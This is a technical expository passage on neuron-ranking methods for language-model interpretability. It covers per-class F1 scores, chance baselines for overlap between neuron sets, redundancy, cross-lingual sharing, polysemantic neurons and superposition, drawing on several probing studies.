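An overall score can hide complete failure on a rare class. Plural proper names make up 0.5% of Fan and colleagues' part-of-speech data, so a probe could get every one of them wrong and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. An analyst who tests an overall ranking should therefore also report the results for each tag.

A common summary is the macro-averaged F1 score, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, used it alongside accuracy for Llama 3 8B. Their data had 2,000 nouns, 2,000 verbs, 500 adjectives and 300 adverbs. A classifier that recognized every noun and verb but labelled all adjectives and adverbs as nouns would have an accuracy of 83% but a macro F1 of only 0.46. Their classifiers, which predicted the next word's part of speech from a small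 set of key neurons in one layer, averaged 84% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.76. This macro F1 is lower than the accuracy, but too high for the classifiers to have failed completely on the rarer classes.

They also tested whether the model needs these neurons. They disabled all 5,228 key neurons, about 1.1% of the total, and counted how often the next word changed its part of speech. As a control, they disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer.

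| Original part of speech | Key neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The results for each class are much more informative than the 41.2% average, since nouns changed less than half as often as verbs. But Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled the neurons for all four classes together, so the table can't show whether the verb neurons matter more for verbs than for nouns. Testing that would require disabling each class's neurons separately and measuring the effect on all four classes.

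A changed part of speech might also mean only that the output has become worse. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, disabled the top five gender neurons in the model OLMo where the next word should be a pronoun. Pronouns became less likely, as expected, but unsuitable words such as verbs became more likely.

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a single-class neuron ranking. In the toy data, n1 and n4 each reach about 67% accuracy on the three classes, but n1 identifies nearly all nouns and n4 nearly all verbs. A noun ranking should be judged by the F1 score for nouns, and preferably also by how well its top neurons separate nouns from each of the other classes.

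Results for rare classes are always uncertain. For plural proper names in Fan and colleagues' data, the 15% held out for testing is about 61 tokens. An accuracy of 90% on 61 tokens has a standard error of almost 4 points, so for this tag, a single split could not confirm the difference between 0.92 for random neurons and 0.96 for Probeless. Repeating the test with different splits and different random sets of neurons would at least show how much the result varies.

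## What shared neurons between classes show

Per-class rankings make it easy to see whether two classes, such as nouns and verbs, share top neurons. Shared neurons don't imply a distributed encoding, in which information about each class is spread over many neurons. In the toy data, all three classes share neuron n2, and n2 alone is enough to classify 97% of tokens correctly.

### Spread, sharing and redundancy

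Overlap between rankings can seem to support three claims, but a different measurement bears on each:

- Information about one class is spread over many neurons, so a few of them can't identify it. To test this, one trains probes for the class on more and more neurons and finds where the F1 score levels off.
- One neuron helps to identify several classes. Overlap between per-class rankings bears on this claim, and so do the neuron's average activations in every class.
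- Several neurons carry the same information. To test this, one sets the top neurons aside, retrains the probe on others and measures how little accuracy falls. Correlations between neurons are also informative.

Spread and redundancy are especially easy to confuse. Suppose two classes are equally common, and one layer has 100 independent neurons. For each neuron, the class averages are 0.4 standard deviations apart. Another layer has 100 exact copies of one neuron, whose class averages are 4 standard deviations apart. The table shows the best possible accuracy using different numbers of neurons from each layer.

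| Neurons used | 100 weak, independent neurons | 100 copies of a strong neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 98% |
| 10 | 74% | 98% |
| 50 | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 98% | 98% |

Probeless would give every neuron in a layer the same score, so a long list of equally good neurons is consistent with both cases. Retraining on half of them barely distinguishes the cases either. The difference is obvious only when a few neurons are kept, but many published tests keep hundreds.

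### Measuring overlap

The simplest measure of overlap is the number of neurons two top-ranked sets share. One can also divide this number by the size of each set or by the size of their union. If two sets of equal size share a fraction s of their neurons, those neurons make up s / (2 − s) of the union. Two sets of 100 neurons that share 70 therefore overlap by 70% relative to set size but 54% relative to the union, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

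Random sets overlap too. If each of i sets contains M of N neurons, the expected number that all of them share is

N × (M / N)^i

Two random sets of 100 neurons drawn from 768 share about 13 neurons on average, and three sets share about 1.7, as Antverg and Belinkov also calculated. The number shared by two sets has a standard deviation of about 3, so an overlap of 7 to 19 would not be unusual for random sets.

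The sets often differ in size because some classes need more neurons than others. If determiners have 8 neurons and nouns have 40, the overlap can't exceed 20% of the union, even when every determiner neuron is also a noun neuron. Dividing by the size of the smaller set avoids this problem. The overlap expected by chance is then the size of the larger set divided by N.

Chance produces much more sharing when there are many classes. With 20 tags and a random set of 100 neurons for each, a neuron belongs to 2.6 sets on average. About three quarters of the 768 neurons would be in at least two sets, and more than 80 would be in five or more. If each set had only 10 neurons, about 21 neurons would be in at least two. Interpreting a claim that "most neurons are shared by several classes" therefore requires knowing the size of the sets.

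### Comparing a class with itself

Rankings for the same class can also differ between data sets. If two samples of nouns produce lists that share only 30% of their neurons, a 25% overlap between nouns and verbs is close to the most one could expect.

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) ran something close to this check in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*. They trained elastic-net probes to predict whether a word begins a phrase, ends it, falls inside it or forms a phrase of its own. They used the Penn Treebank and two altered versions, in which they replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others from the same grammatical context. One altered sentence reads "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group."

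The table gives the share of top neurons that two data sets have in common.

| Top neurons kept | Chance | Original and one third replaced | Original and two thirds replaced | Both altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 21.2% | 16.2% | 15.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 19.8% | 16.6% | 21.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 25.4% | 20.7% | 26.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 35.7% | 29.6% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 59.1% | 56.4% | 59.4% |

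All of these figures are above chance, but at 10% the lists still differ in about three quarters of their neurons, even though the task and labels are the same. Longer lists overlap more, but the overlap is weaker evidence because it is closer to chance. The 59% overlap is only slightly above its chance level, while the 21% overlap is 21 times its chance level.

Arps and colleagues suggest that the probe relies more on syntax and less on meaning when the sentences are nonsense. This may be part of the explanation, but one might then expect the two altered versions to resemble each other much more than either resembles the original, and they don't. Redundancy could also explain the figures. The same study found that a probe needed only 20–30% of the neurons to match its full accuracy, and that it made little difference whether these were top, random or bottom neurons. When so many sets work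 about equally well, a small change in the data can produce a different list.

In another test, two reconstructions of the sentences' phrase structure from the same model and data agreed with an F1 score of 96.3%. Stable predictions don't guarantee a stable ranking of neurons, since different weights can lead to the same predictions.

Because the text changed between rankings, the figures probably understate how well a ranking would repeat on two ordinary samples. Splitting one corpus in half is a cleaner check, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this for their grammatical phenomena. With a chance level and a repeat level, one can rescale the overlap between two classes:

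(overlap − chance) / (repeat − chance)

Suppose the top 10% of neurons for nouns and the top 10% for verbs share 20% of their members, and repeated rankings of either class share 24%. Subtracting the 10% overlap expected by chance from both figures gives 10/14, or 0.71. The noun-verb overlap is therefore 71% of the way from chance to what the method could show for identical classes, even though 20% looks low.

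### How many neurons a class needs

Some classes seem to need far more neurons than others. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that make up a quarter of each class's weight mass in their translation models. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen, while full stops, question adverbs such as "where", and German postpositions each took fewer than ten. Among semantic labels, months took a couple and locations took many. The researchers conclude that the models spread open classes, which readily gain new words, across more neurons than closed ones.

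Durrani and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, XLNet and two versions of ELMo, an older language model. Interjections and the word "to", which has its own tag in the Penn Treebank, needed few neurons in all four models, while plural proper names needed many. In a semantic scheme, the label for comparisons such as "as tall as you" needed fewer neurons than the label for organizations. The beginnings of verb phrases needed many neurons, and particles inside a phrase needed few.

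The pattern probably depends as much on the classes as on the models. A probe can find every "to" by recognizing one word, and a few neurons may be enough for that. To find plural proper names, it has to combine evidence that a word is a name with evidence that it is plural, for thousands of words. Rarity alone can't explain the difference, since interjections are also rare in newspaper text.

A weight-mass count is also a weak measure of how many neurons a class needs, because it depends on how the penalties treat the many small weights and doesn't show how well a smaller set would have performed. A better test would be to retrain a probe for each class separately and record how its F1 score rises as neurons are added.

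Durrani and colleagues retrained their probes, but for whole property sets. They added neurons from the overall ranking in steps of 1% until accuracy came close to that of a probe with all 9,984 neurons. The table shows how many of BERT's neurons a probe needed to come within half a point, and within two points, of that accuracy.

| Labels | Within 0.5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 | 250 |
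| Semantic tags | 400 | 250 |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 | 600 |
| Detailed syntactic roles (CCG) | 1,500 | 698 |

They take the larger numbers for syntax to mean that the models spread complex information more widely. But the CCG scheme has hundreds of labels, and a set that covers more labels would be larger even if each label needed just as few neurons. Accepting an extra point and a half of error also cuts the CCG count by more than half, so the size of the paper's "minimal" sets depends heavily on the error tolerance as well as on the model.

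### Sharing between related classes

Dalvi and colleagues compared the top neurons of different labels and found some shared by all forms of adjectives and others specific to comparatives ("larger") or superlatives ("largest"). They also compared two annotation schemes for French. One has a single tag for future-tense verbs, while the other separates third-person singular from third-person plural. Several neurons for the two detailed labels corresponded to a single neuron for the general one. They conclude from this that the model recognizes a hierarchy of linguistic properties.

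The examples fit a hierarchy, but this kind of sharing may not mean that a neuron has several functions. A neuron that responds to all adjectives has one function, even though the tag set divides adjectives into three classes. Merging those tags would remove the overlap without changing the model. Before calling a neuron shared, researchers should therefore check whether a broader class describes it just as well, as "noun OR verb" describes n3.

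Models also seem to differ in how much their classes share neurons. BERT and XLNet each needed about 400 neurons for parts of speech, but Durrani and colleagues found that individual labels had far fewer neurons in XLNet. They reason that when the total is similar, fewer neurons per label means less sharing. In an invented example with 400 neurons and 40 labels, if each label has 30 neurons, each neuron belongs to three labels on average. If each label has 12, the average falls to 1.2.

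This is a sensible way to measure sharing across many classes at once, but it has the problems of ranking by weight, because the balance between the L1 and L2 penalties affects how many classes have weight on the same neuron. A difference between two models is more convincing if it persists over a range of penalties.

### Sharing between languages

The clearest overlap in this literature is between the neurons for number in Spanish and those for number in French. Antverg and Belinkov used Probeless to rank the neurons in layer 7 of multilingual BERT separately for each language and attribute. The top 100 neurons for number in the two languages had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance.

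A difference of 57 neurons can't be due to chance. Both lists are for number, so the result suggests that the model handles number similarly in two related languages, but it doesn't show that different classes, such as singular and plural or nouns and verbs, share neurons. It also doesn't show that the shared neurons work in the same direction in both languages, because Probeless uses absolute differences. A neuron with higher activation for plurals in Spanish and for singulars in French would count as shared. Comparing the signs of the differences would show whether the directions match.

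The linear probe's neuron lists overlapped less across languages than Probeless's did, and the Gaussian probe's lists had almost nothing in common, which Antverg and Belinkov consider a possible weakness. The lack of overlap may also result from greedy selection. If several neurons carry the same information about number, the Gaussian probe keeps one of them, possibly a different one for each language.

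In XLM-R, every pair of lists from Probeless shared at least as many neurons as chance would predict, and usually more, even for unrelated attributes. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some neurons encode several attributes. But a few neurons with very large activations would produce the same overlap, because ranking by differences between averages puts them near the top for every attribute. Repeating the comparison with normalized activations would help distinguish these explanations.

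### Why n2 is on every list

The toy data make it possible to check what an overlap means, because the activations are known. The pairwise Probeless scores give these top-two sets:

| Class | Top two neurons |
|---|---|
| Noun | n1, n2 |
| Verb | n2, n4 |
| Determiner | n2, n3 |

Neuron n2 belongs to all three sets because its activation is high for nouns, intermediate for verbs and low for determiners. It distinguishes the classes on a single scale rather than having a separate function for each.

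The usual inference from shared neurons to distributed encoding therefore fails here, because the shared neuron is the one that concentrates the most information. If the model had only n1, n3 and n4, a probe would need at least two neurons to separate the classes well. But all three sets would still share n1, which can't tell verbs from determiners.

The overlap also depends on the score, even when the activations stay the same. If we score neurons by the absolute difference from the rest, the sets become n1 and n2 for nouns, n4 and n1 for verbs, and n2 and n3 for determiners. Nouns and verbs now appear to share n1, nouns and determiners appear to share n2, and no neuron appears to be shared by all three.

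Two sets of two neurons drawn at random from the same four share one neuron on average, so each pair of sets in the table has exactly the overlap expected by chance. This baseline is nearly useless with so few neurons. A stricter baseline keeps each neuron's three averages but assigns them to the classes at random. For example, neuron n2 would still have the averages 1.2, 0 and −1.2, but any of the three could be the average for nouns.

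With this baseline, n2 is in all three top-two sets eight times out of nine. It misses one only if the class in the middle on n2 is also the class that stands out on both n1 and n3. So the overlap comes almost entirely from the large spread of n2's averages and is very little evidence of how nouns, verbs and determiners are related. One can do the same with 20 real tags by shuffling each neuron's averages among the tags many times and recomputing the lists. If nouns and proper names share more neurons than in the shuffled data, they have something in common that the large spread of some neurons' averages doesn't explain.

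### Other causes of overlap

Two classes can share a top-ranked neuron because its activation is high for one and low for the other. Dalvi and colleagues' neuron 1902 ranks high for both present-tense and past-tense verbs, but its activations have opposite signs for them. Sharing this neuron doesn't show that the model treats the two classes alike, because the neuron separates them. When an attribute has only two values, such as singular and plural, the pairwise score is the same distance for both, so their rankings are identical and the overlap is 100% for any model.

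The same problem is weaker for attributes with more values. The difference between nouns and verbs counts toward both the noun score and the verb score. It is one of two differences in each score when there are three classes, and one of 19 when there are 20. Overlap between classes is therefore harder to interpret for small tag sets than for large ones.

A neuron can also look shared just because its activations are large. If n4's activations were ten times as large, its pairwise scores would be 11 for nouns, 22 for verbs and 11 for determiners. It would then be at the top of every list, even though it would still identify only verbs.

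In a linear probe, the L2 penalty also causes classes to share neurons, because it shifts part of a noun neuron's weight to all the other classes. A long enough ranked list for verbs will then include noun neurons that don't help tell verbs from determiners.

Correlated neurons can appear on several lists without responding to any of the classes. Neuron b in the earlier example was useful only for removing noise from neuron a. If a is useful for nouns, verbs and adjectives, b may receive a large weight for all of them. The average activations of b would show this, since they would be the same for every class.

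Finally, some labels often occur together in text. For example, full stops come at the end of a sentence, so a neuron that tracks a word's position could rank high for full stops under one labelling scheme and for final position under another. Dalvi and colleagues found such position neurons among the most important in their translation models. To check whether a neuron is tracking position, one could compare full stops with other tokens near the end of a sentence.

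### When low overlap hides shared information

Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. Suppose a layer has 50 groups of four nearly identical neurons, and a lasso probe for each class picks one neuron from each group roughly at random. Two classes that rely on the same information would share an average of 12.5 of their 50 selected neurons, or 25%. An analyst could easily conclude that the classes are mostly separate.

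Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, show how much redundancy there can be. They ranked the neurons in all layers of three models for parts of speech, then retrained probes on only the top or bottom 5% (about 500 neurons).

| Model | Top 5% | Bottom 5% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| RoBERTa | 96.7% | 95.3% |
| XLNet | 96.5% | 91.2% |

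For BERT, the neurons ranked least important do almost as well as those ranked most important. Since the two sets have no neurons in common, much of the information must be available in more than one place. Exact copies could explain this, but so could the weak, independent neurons in the first table, which would also give two separate halves similar accuracy. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the test with 5 or 10 neurons instead of 500.

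The paper concludes that fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, makes linguistic information less redundant in XLNet and RoBERTa. After XLNet was fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, its bottom 5% of neurons reached only 10.3%, while its top 5% still reached 94.7%. BERT's bottom 5% stayed at 94.6% after fine-tuning on the same task.

The bottom set may instead have come mostly from layers that had lost the information. Probes on the upper layers of the fine-tuned XLNet did very badly, with accuracy falling by more than 70% in the worst cases. The lower layers may still have contained many redundant neurons, none of them in the bottom 5%. Testing random sets of neurons from the lower layers would show whether they did.

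A neuron that serves several classes need not have a substitute, although the paper
describes BERT's neurons as "highly polysemous" and "therefore more redundant" to explain why BERT loses less. If the toy model had only n2 and n4, only n2 could tell nouns from determiners, and removing it would lower accuracy from 99.6% to about 64%. With n1 and n3 also in the model, n2 has the same role for the three classes but is easy to replace, because n1 and n3 alone reach 99.7%.

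To avoid being misled by low overlap, researchers can group highly correlated neurons first and count the groups that two classes share. They can also test a probe for one class on the other class's top neurons. If a probe for determiners does as well on the top ten noun neurons as on the top ten determiner neurons, and much better than on ten random ones, the noun neurons contain the information the probe needs even if the two lists share no neurons.

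### Can only elastic net find neurons with several functions?

Fan and colleagues say that, in theory, only elastic-net regularization can find both single-function and multi-function neurons, and that other methods, such as Probeless, can't find multi-function ones. They make this claim in their discussion of limitations but don't test it, and it is hard to defend.

Probeless is a counterexample, since it puts n2 on the lists for all three toy classes. If having several functions means being important for several classes, one can find such neurons by comparing the lists from any method that ranks neurons for each class. IoU goes further, because Mu and Andreas's formulas describe a single neuron with several concepts at once.

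The claim may come from confusing groups of neurons with neurons that have several functions. The L2 penalty favours correlated neurons that together help predict one class, but this isn't evidence of how many classes each neuron helps predict. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, each elastic-net probe learned a single yes-or-no concept, so its weights contain no information about a neuron's other functions.

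A better argument for linear probes in general is that they can detect the value of a shared neuron, which a method that scores each neuron separately would miss. Neuron n3 is equally high for nouns and verbs, so by itself it separates nouns from the rest with at most 67% accuracy, and Probeless gives it a low score for nouns. A linear probe can combine it with n4. Subtracting 1.45 times n4 from n3 lowers the verb average to about −0.8, the same as for determiners, and leaves nouns at 0.8. A cut-off at zero then classifies about 93% of tokens correctly.

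However, this advantage comes from combining neurons, which lasso, ridge, unpenalized and Gaussian probes can do as well as the elastic net. Antverg and Belinkov's interventions are also evidence against the claim. When they changed the top Probeless neurons for one attribute, other features of the word often changed too, and they conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model also uses for other attributes. Their changes to the neurons were unnaturally large, so some of the side effects may have another cause, but "incapable" is clearly too strong.

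Fan and colleagues are right that none of these methods labels a neuron as having several functions. A ranking for nouns looks the same whether its top neuron responds only to nouns or also to dates and quotation marks.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Overlap between classes in the same property set is poor evidence that a neuron is polysemantic, because the classes are usually related, as comparatives and superlatives are. A neuron shared by month names and opening brackets would be a better candidate, but finding one requires using labels from very different schemes or checking which inputs activate the neuron most.

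The words that most activate a neuron sometimes include a few that don't seem to belong with the rest. Dalvi and colleagues list the top ten words for one neuron in an English–French translation model. Nine are months and the tenth is "presidential". The top words for a negation neuron include "no", "not" and "neither", but also "whether" and "appeal". The odd words could be signs of a second function, or they might simply occur in similar contexts to the others, but ten words are too few to tell.

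*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) treats polysemantic neurons as a basic obstacle to explaining language models. The survey covers methods that use one language model to describe the neurons of another. In an early attempt from 2023, GPT-4 described each neuron in GPT-2 XL, and a second step scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 descriptions scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

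If most neurons are polysemantic, we would expect low scores, since a single description can't cover several unrelated functions. But a vague description or a poor prediction would also lower the score. As Feldhus and Kopf point out, the test relies on another opaque model, so it can't isolate the cause.

They attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a model represents a large number of concepts as combinations of neurons. Two neurons are enough to illustrate this with three concepts:

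| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a concept, one multiplies the activations by that concept's row and adds the results. If only A is present, A scores 1 and B and C each score −0.5, so a cut-off at 0.25 identifies the right concept. If A and B are both present, their activations add up and each scores only 0.5. The arrangement saves space but works best when concepts rarely occur together. Each concept has its own direction, which is a specific combination of neurons, and every neuron is shared by more than one concept.

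Superposition leads to shared neurons, but neurons can also be shared without it. Suppose a model has two neurons and only two concepts, with activations of (0.71, 0.71) for one and (0.71, −0.71) for the other. Both concepts use both neurons equally, although there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. The neurons are shared only because the concepts' directions don't line up with individual neurons.

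For the same reason, overlap between part-of-speech tags can't show that a model is short of space. The differences between the averages of 20 tags span at most 19 dimensions, and a layer of BERT has 768. Any shortage would come from everything else the layer has to represent.

Evidence about shared neurons of one kind doesn't automatically apply to another. Feldhus and Kopf define neurons as units inside a feed-forward block, where an activation function acts on each unit separately. This makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with individual units. Most rankings of BERT's neurons use layer outputs, which have no such function, so shared neurons may be even more common there.

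Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the separate concepts as latents. If this works, related classes should still share latents for what they have in common, but unrelated classes should mostly stop overlapping. Recent results are mixed. Feldhus and Kopf cite findings from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues found much the same on 113 tasks. But those results concern how well a probe can predict labels, and a latent could separate two functions of a polysemantic neuron without improving a probe that already has access to every neuron.
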